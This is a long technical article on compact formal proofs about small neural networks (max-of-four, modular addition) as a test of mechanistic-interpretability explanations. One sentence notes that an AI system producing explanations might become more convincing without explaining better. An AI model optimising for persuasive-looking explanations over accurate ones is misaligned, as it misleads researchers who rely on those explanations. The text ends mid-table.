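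The transformer takes a sequence of four tokens, each a number from 0 to 63, and is trained to output the largest. The 64 tokens are unrelated symbols to an untrained network, so it has to learn that 41 is larger than 40. The transformer has one layer with one attention head and represents each token as a list of 32 numbers. It has 8,320 weights, with no biases and no MLP, the block of ordinary neurons that follows the attention heads in most transformers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, or less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. Their average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92%.

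### How the network finds the maximum

The network produces its answer at the last position. The attention head there scores each of the four tokens based on that token (the key) and the last token (the query). A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the four tokens' contributions and converts the result into 64 logits, one per possible answer. The last token also affects the logits through a connection that bypasses the head.

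The softmax is the only nonlinear step, so one can multiply the other matrices together in advance. This splits the network into three parts:

logits = softmax(QK circuit) · OV circuit + direct path

Apart from small effects of position, each part is a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. The QK circuit gives the attention score for each pair of query and key tokens. The OV circuit gives the logits that each token contributes if the head attends to it. The direct path gives the logits that the last token contributes without going through the head.

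The QK table is almost rank one, meaning that each entry is nearly the product of one number for the query and one for the key. A singular value decomposition splits a table into such products and orders them by size. The first has a size of about 7,800 and the next about 13. The query's number is nearly the same for all queries, while the key's number is higher for larger tokens, so the head attends more to larger tokens whatever the query is. Increasing a token by one adds about 1.24 to its score. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, a token gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the next smaller one.

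The OV table copies tokens by raising each token's own logit by about 22 more than the average other logit. Copying fails only for tokens up to about 6, which rarely matters because all four tokens are that small in only about 1 in 7,000 sequences. The direct path's entries average about 2.5 in size.

These averages also indicate which sequences are difficult. If the largest token is 50 and the next is 45, the 50 gets about 480 times as much attention as the 45. But in the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the three copies of 49 together get 47% of the attention. The head then puts the logit for 50 only about 1.5 above the logit for 49, and the direct path could reverse that order.

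### Why length means checking time

A proof's length is the number of operations in its computation, excluding the work of finding the proof. Jason Gross, the lead author, told Filan in a 2025 podcast interview (*40*) that a compact proof is one that is quick to check, however long somebody studied the network beforehand.

This makes proof length a usable measure of how good an explanation is. Without understanding the network at all, one can prove an accuracy of about 50% by running it on half the inputs, and the bound grows in proportion to the computation. An explanation helps if it leads to a better bound for the same computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations in mechanistic interpretability, uses the tightness of the bound to measure accuracy and the compactness of the proof to measure simplicity. Tightening the bound tends to lengthen the proof,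 and a good explanation improves the best available trade-off between them.

Simpler measures have loopholes. Gross pointed out to Filan that the usual test, which scrambles whatever an explanation leaves out, gives a perfect score to the whole network offered as an explanation of itself. Rewarding short descriptions also leaves a loophole. If a network always finds the maximum, "it computes the maximum" is a short and perfect description of its behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the network does it. A proof has to connect the description to the weights, which takes computation.

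A proof also has to account for the parts of the network that seem to do nothing. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the QK circuit to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. For most purposes, that is good evidence that this part is unimportant. But it isn't zero in the real network, so anyone writing a proof has to assume its most harmful values (pessimal ablation) instead of dropping it. In the interview, Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows and also having to show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that would kill them.

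### From brute force to the cubic proof

Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof takes 2⁴⁷ operations, about 140 trillion. That looks too high, because it implies 8 million operations per sequence, while the matrix multiplications take only about 70,000. Even at 2⁴⁰ operations, brute force would be by far the longest of the proofs.

The computation required for the cubic proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64, and 64³ is only about 262,000. According to Gross, the only insight the proof needs is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token; the proof treats everything else as error.

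Suppose the largest token is 50, and consider one wrong answer, say 49. Let vᵢ be the amount by which attending to token i favours 49 over 50, and let wᵢ be the exponential of that token's score. The head then favours 49 over 50 by

s = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

If s plus the contribution of the direct path is negative, the network prefers 50. The proof needs the largest value that s can take, given that the 50 always gets the share of attention its score gives it. Without this constraint, the weighted average s would be largest with all the weight on the largest v. The head would then give no attention to the 50, the network would fail on every input, and the bound would be 0%.

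Now suppose that two of the smaller tokens, x and y, are different, and that neither is in the last position. Define p = wₓ(vₓ − s) and q = w_y(v_y − s), the amounts by which the two tokens pull the average up or down. Since s is the average, the pulls of all four tokens add up to zero. Replacing y with a second x changes this sum by p − q, and replacing x with a second y changes it by q − p. One of these changes is zero or positive, so at least one of the replacements leaves s as high as it was or higher. A sequence with both x and y is therefore never worse than the worse of the two sequences with a repeated token. (This ignores position. The full proof assumes the worst order and the worst positional effects.)

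It follows that the worst sequences contain at most three different tokens: the maximum, the last token and one other. Gross and colleagues call these pure sequences. If the network is right on (20, 20, 50, 30) and on (49, 49, 50, 30), it must also be right on (20, 49, 50, 30), so there is no need to run it on that sequence.

The bound is loose because the proof counts every sequence it can't verify as wrong. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences that end in 30 and have one 50 and two smaller tokens in the first three positions. If the pure sequences pass for every smaller token except 48 and 49, the proof counts as right the 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences that contain neither 48 nor 49. It counts the other 588 as wrong, although the network may well be right on many of them.

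The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and shows that average accuracy is at least 95.3%. It also works for longer sequences. For networks trained to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, the lower bounds were 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, and each took less than two minutes to compute. Brute force on 20 tokens would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3.

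### Proofs shorter than cubic

Gross told Filan that the search for a proof began with a target length, such as quadratic in the vocabulary size. The target length determines how finely the proof can divide the inputs into cases. A proof of quadratic length can cover all pairs of tokens but not all triples, so the sub-cubic proofs cannot check every combination of maximum, last token and third token.

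The proof groups the small tokens together. It chooses a gap, say 5, and considers only sequences whose other tokens are either equal to the maximum or at least 5 below it. It then assumes that each small token draws as much attention as the most attractive of them and harms the logits as much as the most harmful, even if those are two different tokens. The bound remains useful under these assumptions because attention falls off so fast. Three tokens that are each 5 below the maximum together get about 0.6% of the attention. However, the proof must count every sequence with a token inside the gap as wrong. If the maximum is 50 and the other three tokens are smaller, that is 22% of the sequences.

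The proof also has to add up contributions that depend on different pairs of tokens. The direct path contributes f(x, y), which depends on the last token x and the wrong answer y. The OV contribution of the maximum is g(y, z), which depends on y and the maximum z. We want the largest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) without going through all triples. In the following made-up example, each variable has two possible values.

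| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f, first x | 11 | −9 |
| f, second x | 9 | −11 |
| g, first z | −9 | 11 |
| g, second z | −11 | 9 |

The true maximum of the sum is 11 − 9 = 2. If we maximise f and g separately, we get 11 + 11 = 22, because f reaches its maximum at y = 1 and g at y = 2. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this overestimate with what they call the mean+diff trick. They average f over x, which gives 10 for y = 1 and −10 for y = 2, and add these averages to g before maximising. The result is at most 1. The remainder, f minus its average, is also at most 1, so the bound is 2, which is exact in this example. The trick works if f varies a lot with y and little with x. Otherwise the bound may be worse than the naive one. The trick suits the direct path, which mainly favours larger answers regardless of the last token.

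One can save further operations by not multiplying out the tables. The low-rank proofs keep the largest product in a table, such as the "larger tokens get more attention" part of the QK circuit, and only bound what is left over. The plain way to do this is to use the largest singular value of the remainder, which limits how much it can stretch any list of numbers. A better way uses the fact that only differences within a row matter, since adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the attention weights unchanged. For a product of matrices A and B, the largest difference within row r is at most

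Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · (largest difference within row k of B)

and computing this takes much less work than multiplying A by B. The quadratic proofs apply the rule repeatedly and never multiply out the full matrices of the QK circuit. They lose a lot of accuracy, because small errors from several matrices compound.

### What the proofs achieve

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies on each network. The table gives the averages and standard deviations over the 151 networks for the main strategies. Gross and colleagues rounded the last two columns to powers of two.

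| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 ± 0.009 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 ± 0.080 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK, row differences | 0.675 ± 0.035 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank QK, singular values only | 0.284 ± 0.072 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path, row differences | 0.633 ± 0.062 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
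| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic QK | 0.316 ± 0.037 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | 0.283 ± 0.036 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

A program that always answered 63 would be right 6.1% of the time, so a lower bound of 28% on accuracy is still informative. The bound of 0.0000034 is vacuous. It guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, probably those that repeat a single token above 6 four times, because they contain no smaller tokens for which the proof must assume the worst case.

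Going from brute force to the cubic proof lowers the accuracy bound by 4.6 percentage points and reduces computation by a factor of at least 30,000. The next step reduces computation by a factor of about 16 and lowers the bound by another 25 points. The low-rank and quadratic proofs save almost no further computation at this size, because they all still multiply out the OV table. They would save noticeably more only with a larger vocabulary, longer lists and a more efficient way of handling the OV circuit.

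Sampling does better than any of these proofs if a statistical answer is enough. The cubic proof takes about as many operations as running the model on 500 random inputs. If all 500 outputs were correct, one could conclude with 95% confidence that the model's accuracy is at least 99.4%.

### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers one would still have to look up if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were exactly right. They call this count the unexplained dimensionality. The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box that assigns 64 logits to each of 64⁴ sequences, so the count is 64⁵, or 2³⁰. The cubic proof assumes that the network splits into circuits, but assumes nothing about the contents of the circuits' tables. Three of these tables have 4,096 entries each, and with two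 small ones for position the count is 12,800, or about 2¹⁴.

Across all the proofs, the shorter ones tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that a compact proof requires understanding. The evidence is suggestive at best, since most of the trend comes from the huge drop between brute force and the other proofs. The sub-cubic proofs in the table all have 2¹² or 2¹³ unexplained dimensions, and the low-rank QK proofs are slightly longer than the rest even though they are among those with the fewest. The measure is also crude, because it doesn't account for each table being a product of narrower matrices. As a result, the cubic proof's count of 12,800 dimensions exceeds the number of weights in the network.

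Two observations from individual proofs are more convincing. The OV circuit, which was hard to compress, is also the part whose inner workings nobody could explain. We know that it copies, but not how it tells 64 tokens apart using lists of only 32 numbers. A proof can also teach us something about the network. Replacing every row of the direct path with the average row barely changed the bound, so the direct path can depend very little on the last token.

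The other finding is that, among proofs of equal length, a more faithful explanation of the network tended to give a tighter bound. The low-rank QK proofs all treat the QK table as rank one, which is more nearly true of some of the 151 networks than of others. Gross and colleagues measured how true it is by dividing the table's largest singular value by its second largest. The higher this ratio, the tighter the bound tended to be. For the plain singular-value strategy, the ratio explained 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. In the four other settings they tried, with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, it explained between 22% and 42%, so much of the variation has other causes.

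Across all the strategies combined, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. More understanding allows a shorter proof, but a shorter proof discards more detail, which loosens the bound. Only a perfect explanation would avoid this. Gross told Filan that existing mechanistic interpretability work does very badly if judged strictly by the standard of compact proofs, although it has been reasonably good at discovering meaningful structure.

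### How far the method reaches

This network is unusually easy to prove things about because it has no MLP. Its only nonlinearity is a softmax, so a proof can collapse nearly everything into a few tables. In a network with layers of nonlinear neurons, a proof must also account for how the neurons switch on and off together, and Gross described nonlinearities as the parts that seem hardest to compress. The task is also a toy, with an exact formula for the right answer. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insight.

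The general arguments are written on paper, and no proof assistant has checked them. Like many verification methods, they also assume exact arithmetic. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods could bound the effect of rounding, but they left this for future work.

The proofs assume that all sequences are equally likely, but they can be adapted to other distributions. They bound performance separately for each group of inputs, so reweighting the groups gives a new bound without a new argument. The bound would be poor for a distribution made up mostly of sequences with several nearly equal tokens, because the sub-cubic proofs do not establish that the model gets those sequences right.

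The immediate obstacle for larger networks is that someone has to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), with Gross as a corresponding author, outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that learns to describe a model's activations in many layers at once as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The proof first computes the loss the model would have if this description were exact. It then bounds how far the real activations can be from the described ones at each layer.

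To be shorter than brute force, such a proof has to handle features one at a time rather than every input, which is accurate only if the features don't interact. At each neuron, the proof therefore keeps the feature with the largest effect and treats the others as error. In a story-writing language model with 33 million weights, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on average. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's error in describing the activations, and to 92% with a 25% increase. The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the whole model.

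Gross did not expect compact proofs about large deployed models in their present form. But where the stakes are high enough, developers could change a model to fit whatever partial explanation they have. Gross thought proofs would then take a great deal of work, but saw no fundamental obstacle to them.

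## How small unexplained errors in that transformer add up to an empty bound

In the shortest proofs about the max-of-four transformer, most of the loss in the accuracy bound comes from the table of attention scores, the QK circuit. This is odd, because Gross and colleagues understand that table better than any other part of the network. The rule "larger tokens get more attention" describes it almost perfectly, but it is hard to prove how well the rule fits without computing the table.

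### Four matrices and their remainders

The table is a product of four matrices. The embedding is used twice, once to turn each possible last token into a list of 32 numbers and once to do the same for the token that receives the attention. The query and key matrices (32 by 32 each) transform these lists. Together the four matrices hold 6,144 numbers, and computing the table from them takes about 262,000 multiplications.

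The difference hardly matters for a network this small. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan asked Gross what was wrong with just multiplying the matrices, and Gross agreed that this would be feasible even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But two matrices with a nonlinear layer between them can't be multiplied into one, and working through the possible combinations of active neurons soon takes as long as running the network on every input. A short proof about such a network has to control errors along a chain of matrices that nobody can multiply out in advance. We can try this on the max-of-four transformer and compare the resulting bound with the true value.

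Gross and his co-authors take the two largest rank-one components out of each embedding and the largest one out of each of the query and key matrices. Each embedding is then a sum of three pieces and each of the other matrices is a sum of two, so the full product expands into 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 smaller products. In 35 of these, at least one factor has rank one, so the product does too, and adding all 35 exactly takes little computation. The last one is the product of the four remainders, which is the structureless error.

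What matters for attention is how much the entries within one row of this error can differ. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the answer is at most 1.85. Increasing a token by one raises its entry in the full table by about 7 (this is the 1.24 of the previous section before the network divides by √32). The error is therefore worth about a quarter of a step in token size, too little to make the head prefer a smaller token. But one only knows the figure of 1.85 after multiplying out the remainders. Other methods prove weaker bounds for the same network:

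| Method | Bound on the row difference | Steps in token size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the remainders and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row differences, with some of the matrices multiplied out | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the multiplied-out error | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four remainders, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
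| Frobenius norms of the four remainders, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Only the last two methods can be computed in about one pass over the weights, which is the minimum for any proof that reads the whole network.

The proof has to subtract the error bound from the largest token's lead in the scores. A bound near 6 removes about one step of that lead, and a proof of this kind still certifies 64% accuracy for this network. A bound of 97 could cancel a lead of 14 steps. Roughly, the proof can then certify a sequence only if every smaller token is at least 14 below the maximum, which holds for about 40% of sequences. The largest token also needs some extra lead, and the certified accuracy is 29%. With a bound of 2,732, the required lead would be 390 steps, but tokens only go up to 63. The proof could certify only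 sequences that repeat one token four times, so the accuracy bound would be vacuous.

According to the paper's main text, bounding the four errors separately gives a trivial bound. This is true when the errors are bounded with Frobenius norms, but the row-difference method takes about as much work and gives a bound of 29%, which is poor but not empty.

### 32,768 against 181

Each entry of the error is a sum over paths through the four remainder matrices. A path passes through one of 32 coordinates between each matrix and the next. This happens three times, so there are 32³ = 32,768 paths. Each path contributes a product of four numbers, one from each matrix.

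Suppose that every number in the remainders has size ε and that we don't know the signs. Each path then contributes either ε⁴ or −ε⁴. If all the contributions have the same sign, the entry is

32,768 ε⁴

If the signs in the remainders are like coin flips, most of the sum cancels. Two different paths always differ in at least one of their four numbers, so their contributions are uncorrelated and the variances simply add up. The typical size of the entry is then

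√32,768 ε⁴ ≈ 181 ε⁴

A proof that uses only the sizes of the numbers has to allow for the larger figure, which is 181 times the typical one. For k matrices of width d, this ratio is d^((k − 1)/2), so each additional matrix multiplies it by √d. At a width of 4,096, which is common in language models, four matrices give a ratio of about 262,000.

The real remainders behave much like the coin flips. The norms that Gross and colleagues report imply that a typical entry has size 0.22 in the embedding remainders and 0.14 in the query and key remainders. A typical entry of the error is actually about 0.19, close to the 0.17 or so that these sizes would produce with random signs and far below the roughly 30 they would produce if all the signs agreed.

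This also explains the 2,732, which is roughly 30 × 64 × √2. The 30 is the case of perfect agreement. The 64 arises because the method uses the norm of the whole embedding when a single row would be enough, which adds a factor of 8 at each end. The √2 comes from comparing two entries instead of one.

Perfect agreement would need a very regular arrangement of signs. For example, the sign of each entry in the query matrix would have to be the sign of its row times the sign of its column. A 32 by 32 matrix like that has a singular value of 32ε, while random signs give a largest singular value of about 11ε. Computing singular values can therefore rule out the arrangement, though it takes more computation than adding up squares. In the example, this lowers the worst case from 32,768 ε⁴ to about 4,096 ε⁴, which is still 23 times the typical size. The bounds in the table follow the same pattern,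 and methods that do more multiplication generally rule out more of the unfavorable arrangements.

### From one product to networks in general

ARC and Gross's group both generalise from this case. A short explanation of a network leaves parts out, and a proof has to bound every way those parts could combine. Showing that they don't combine badly amounts to proving that they have no harmful structure, and there may be no short way to do that. If this is right, the bounds from short proofs get worse with every layer until they are empty.

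A short explanation of this transformer clearly leaves something out, and it's hard to see how an ordinary trained network could be different, since training stops when the weights are good enough, whether or not they can be described simply. But an unexplained remainder doesn't by itself make the bound empty. Gross described to Filan an ideal proof whose length is the number of weights plus the number of data points, whereas the length of a brute-force proof is the product of the two. The ideal proof is long enough to check every weight in the remainder individually, but too short to check their combinations.

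A proof has to bound the combinations because it must rule out every way its conclusion could fail. ARC gives an example from an image network where a neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. The weights between the two make the later neuron's behaviour look obvious, but a proof would still have to rule out a third neuron, an "anti-curve detector", that cancels the signal. Researchers who study such circuits by experiment don't check for this unless they have a reason to. In practice, these checks take up most of the work in a proof. Gross estimated that essentially all of the computation in the max-of-four proofs, and in later proofs about networks for group multiplication, goes into accounting for the difference between the idealised network and the real one.

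"Every combination" overstates the problem a little. In the attention table, 35 of the 36 products needed no worst-case assumption, because computing their exact sum took little compute. A proof about attention can also ignore any error that shifts a whole row equally. Only the remaining error needs a worst-case assumption, and good mathematics can shrink it.

The step from there to "no short proof" is the most debatable. ARC supports it with examples of things that seem to happen for lack of structure but that nobody could prove when it wrote in 2024: that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, that the Collatz procedure always ends at 1, that the outputs of certain cryptographic hash functions look random, and that a gas spreads through a room in some formal models. These illustrate the difficulty, but not all of them are good analogies. The statements about π and Collatz concern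 infinitely many cases. A network has finitely many weights, and if it also has finitely many inputs, a brute-force proof always exists, so the only question is how much shorter a proof can be. The hash function is a closer match, because checking every case is possible there too but takes too long.

Gross gave Filan an example much closer to neural networks. Sufficiently long random lists of numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other, and networks seem to rely on this to keep unrelated features apart. Verifying that the lists in a particular collection are nearly perpendicular requires comparing every pair, which means 1.25 billion comparisons for 50,000 lists. According to Gross, a generally faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless the lists are chosen by a systematic rule.

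None of this shows that short proofs are impossible. Gross and colleagues only speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors fail to build up across layers. They point to work on error correction in randomly initialised networks, which have had no training that could have created such a reason. The singular values are slight evidence against this speculation, because computing them proves the absence of one kind of structure with a moderate amount of computation.

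### Replacing the remainder with random numbers

The argument also assumes that the remainder is noise. Gross and colleagues tested this for the attention table by replacing the four remainders with random values 100 times, either reshuffling the real entries or drawing new ones from a normal distribution. The largest row difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so chance alone does not explain it.

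They noticed that the errors are biggest where both tokens are large, and suspect that training had little reason to remove them there. When the maximum is large, the next largest token is usually further below it, so a little noise does less harm. The singular values also suggest that the embedding remainders contain leftover structure. Their largest singular value is about 3.8, while that of a random matrix with entries of the same size would be about 3.0. The query and key remainders match the random prediction of roughly 1.5.

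The real error is four standard deviations above the random one, but only 1.4 times as large. The one-pass row-difference bound is more than 50 times the real error. Whatever pattern this remainder contains therefore explains very little of the slack, nearly all of which comes from the worst-case assumption.

By contrast, in very preliminary experiments on small networks for modular addition, Gross found that randomising the supposed noise made the bounds collapse about as steeply as shortening the proofs did. If replacing a network's noise with a random substitute changes its performance, the original noise was doing something that the explanation had missed. On this evidence, Gross thought that only a narrow range of explanations are complete apart from real noise and still impossible to prove. Filan also recalled that several published explanations held up worse than people had expected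 under causal scrubbing, a test that scrambles whatever an explanation leaves out.

So an empty bound can have two causes, and randomising the remainder helps to tell them apart. If the network still works, the explanation is probably fine and the bound is empty because of the worst-case assumption. If the network stops working, the explanation is incomplete, and it would be a mistake to relax the standard of proof before finding out what is missing. The test relies on sampling, so it cannot replace the proof.

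### Should proof remain the goal?

ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". It values the compact-proofs work as a starting point for methods that assume there is no structure until someone points some out.

Gross began the project to get proofs but later came to value them more as a test of explanations, because producing explanations can be automated. OpenAI had used one language model to label the neurons of another, and Gross told Filan that it is hard to say how much to trust such labels. A powerful system that learns to produce convincing explanations may become more convincing without explaining any better. A proof is a safer target, because a checker can confirm that it is valid before anyone scores it by its length and bound. A proof can still help test an explanation when large error terms make its bound vacuous, because researchers can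 compare the sizes of those terms to see which part of the network they understand least.

Filan objected that a bound on average performance would do little about the failures that worry people, such as a rare catastrophe or an output that only looks good. Gross answered that one can prove things about a much wider set of inputs than the training data, and let a second model judge whether each output is harmful. The judge need not be very reliable. If the proof is short enough to follow, it shows which parts of the network make the outputs pass the judge, and a person can see whether those outputs pass for a good reason.

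Gross also argued that modest theorems can have large consequences. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". This proof rules out every attack that lets an outsider run arbitrary code, since such code could print something. A statistical finding that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule out any of these attacks. The example is convincing, but it makes a proof about a large network look harder to get, because the proof has to exclude so much. Filan grew more pessimistic during the conversation for this reason, and Gross thought that was warranted.

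A third possibility is to change the network until a proof succeeds. Gross was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise that has no function. In the max-of-four transformer, deleting the remainders of the query and key matrices would remove the structureless error, because a product with a zero factor is zero. The deletion would probably do no harm. Gross recalled that replacing the attention table with its rank-one part slightly improved the network.

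The embedding remainder adds noise to the attention scores, but it also carries information the network needs, because the network uses the same embedding to copy tokens to the output and must tell 64 tokens apart to do so. Gross expected this to be the harder problem in general, since one can't suppress noise that comes from another circuit's useful work. The remedy would be to replace arrangements that merely happen to work on average with systematic ones, such as vectors chosen by a rule that limits how much they overlap. Nobody knows how much this would reduce a large model's performance, and, as with certified training, the proof would apply only to the altered model.

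The guaranteed safe AI programme, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), keeps proof as the goal. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI system meets the specification. Filan found it unclear whether the certificate should cover the AI system or its outputs, such as the code it writes. Gross had no doubt that outputs are the better target. In Gross's view, if a general language model can write a small dedicated program for a job in a critical system, the system should run that program instead of the model, because the program takes less compute and is much easier to verify.

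This works only for jobs that a verifiable program can do well. Filan pointed out that aircraft still have pilots and airports still have controllers, apparently because people do parts of the work better than any verifiable program could. Gross accepted that some high-stakes tasks may need the messy system. In that case, Gross would simplify the network, find out how it does the task, and have an AI write a new program on the same principles. The plan then depends on interpretability again, but the explanation only has to be good enough to build a replacement and no longer has to account for every remainder.

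### What cheap AI-written proofs change

Finding proofs has become far easier since that conversation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the language model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), whose authors include Gross and Agrawal of the compact-proofs paper, reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

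The fact that a language model wrote such proofs is little reason to distrust them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits these models particularly well. If the model makes something up, the proof checker, a small program that has itself been verified, rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

The theorems about the libraries are worst-case guarantees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points that developers had previously tested by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Claude proved that, within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more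 than 150 million digits, so a worst-case guarantee can be informative even when it covers a very large set of inputs.

Proofs about programs can be informative because programs have structure that neural networks lack. A loop treats the millionth byte much as it treats the first, so a single statement that stays true after every pass covers every byte. Gross told Filan that finding such statements is the most interesting part of these proofs and that the rest is long, tedious case analysis. The remainders of the attention table have no similar regularity that a proof could use. Programs also come with exact specifications, such as "does not crash", but there is no exact specification of harmlessness for a chatbot.

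The proofs are also long. The one for Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, while Andrew Wiles's original had 129 pages. The libraries described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point. This is acceptable for software if the checker can handle it. Gross warned in 2025 that checking time can grow much faster than the code, citing a check from Gross's own doctoral thesis that would have taken over 4,000 millennia. But for a neural network, the whole difficulty is the length of the check. Brute force already gives a perfect bound for the max-of-four transformer, but it requires a long check, and skill in finding proofs doesn't shorten that check.

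Making proofs easier to find therefore doesn't affect ARC's main argument, which is about which short proofs exist. But searching for proofs could show how much of the slack is avoidable. A better idea, the row-difference method, cut the bound on the attention error from the 2,732 given by Frobenius norms to 97, with about the same amount of checking. Gross and colleagues do not show that 97 is the best possible for a proof of that length. A system that can try thousands of such ideas might get closer to 1.85, or it might fail so consistently that the pessimists' case becomes much stronger.

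## Networks for modular and group arithmetic, where a better explanation rescues the bound

The max-of-four transformer has no layers of ReLU neurons, which seem to be the hardest part of a network to cover with a short proof. Two later projects, both with Gross as a co-author, studied small networks that do have such a layer. Other researchers had already published explanations of these networks, but none led to a useful bound without running the network on every input. Both projects obtained such a bound by using a more detailed explanation.

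### Modular addition on circles

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 58, counting past 58 returns to 0, so 40 + 30 = 11. A network for this task receives two numbers a and b and must pick their sum from the 59 possible answers. There are only 3,481 pairs, and a computer can check them all in an instant, so the purpose of proving a guarantee here is to test the method.

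In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a transformer with 512 ReLU neurons and a fixed attention pattern that weights a and b equally. They trained it on 80% of the pairs, and the trained model gives the correct answer for all 3,481. It uses the "pizza" algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues described and named in 2023.

The network places each number on a circle, with a at the angle ka. Here k is 2π/59 times a whole number, the frequency. At frequency 12, adding one to a moves its point by 12/59 of a turn. The network then averages the points for a and b. Their midpoint lies in the direction k(a + b)/2, or exactly opposite, at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| from the centre. The ReLU layer doubles the midpoint's angle, which gives k(a + b) in either case. The last layer compares this with the angle kc of each possible answer c, so the score of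 c is

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

and the right answer scores highest. A single frequency leaves near-ties. At frequency 12, an answer that is wrong by 5 is 60/59 of a turn away, so it ends up almost where the right answer is and its cosine is 0.994. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely combines the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If all four count equally, their cosines add up to 4 for the right answer and to at most 1.9 for any other.

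Earlier accounts left the ReLU layer unexplained. Nanda and colleagues, who started this line of work, described the waves that enter and leave the layer, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every possible input to confirm that it doubles the angle, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid such exhaustive checks. Gromov gave an explicit formula for a related network that squares numbers instead of applying ReLU. According to Yip and colleagues, Gromov's only evidence that trained networks follow this formula was that each neuron's weights roughly match a single frequency.

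### The ReLU layer as a numerical integral

Yip and colleagues found a pattern in the weights that explains the doubling. Each neuron responds almost entirely to one frequency, and its input weights follow a wave with some phase φ, the angle by which the wave is shifted. Its output weights follow a wave too, and their phase is almost exactly 2φ. The phases of the different neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Leaving out the midpoint's distance from the centre, which only scales the total, each neuron adds

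ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ)

to the score of c, multiplied by a weight of its own. A sum like this approximates the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is the value of the curve at φ and whose width is the neuron's weight. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral over the full circle, and this integral has an exact value:

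∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

This is the score the algorithm needs. The identity holds because the curve repeats after a full turn, so shifting it along the circle leaves the area under it unchanged. Shifting it by k(a + b)/2 leaves a, b and c only in the factor cos(k(a + b − c)), and the rest of the integral is the constant ⅔. Gross told Filan that the compression comes from this symmetry. It is enough to show that a single number is positive, because the symmetry extends the result to all inputs and all answers.

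The real network has finitely many rectangles, so its sum is slightly off. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from φ, the curve differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these differences over all the rectangles bounds the total error, with a small extra term for phases that are not exactly doubled. The slope limit is the same for every a, b and c, so one sum with 512 terms covers all the inputs, whereas brute force must evaluate 512 neurons on each of 3,481 pairs. Gross said that for this part of the network, the proof comes close to the ideal length, which is that of reading every weight and every data point once.

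Yip and colleagues give the errors as a fraction of the integral's average size:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
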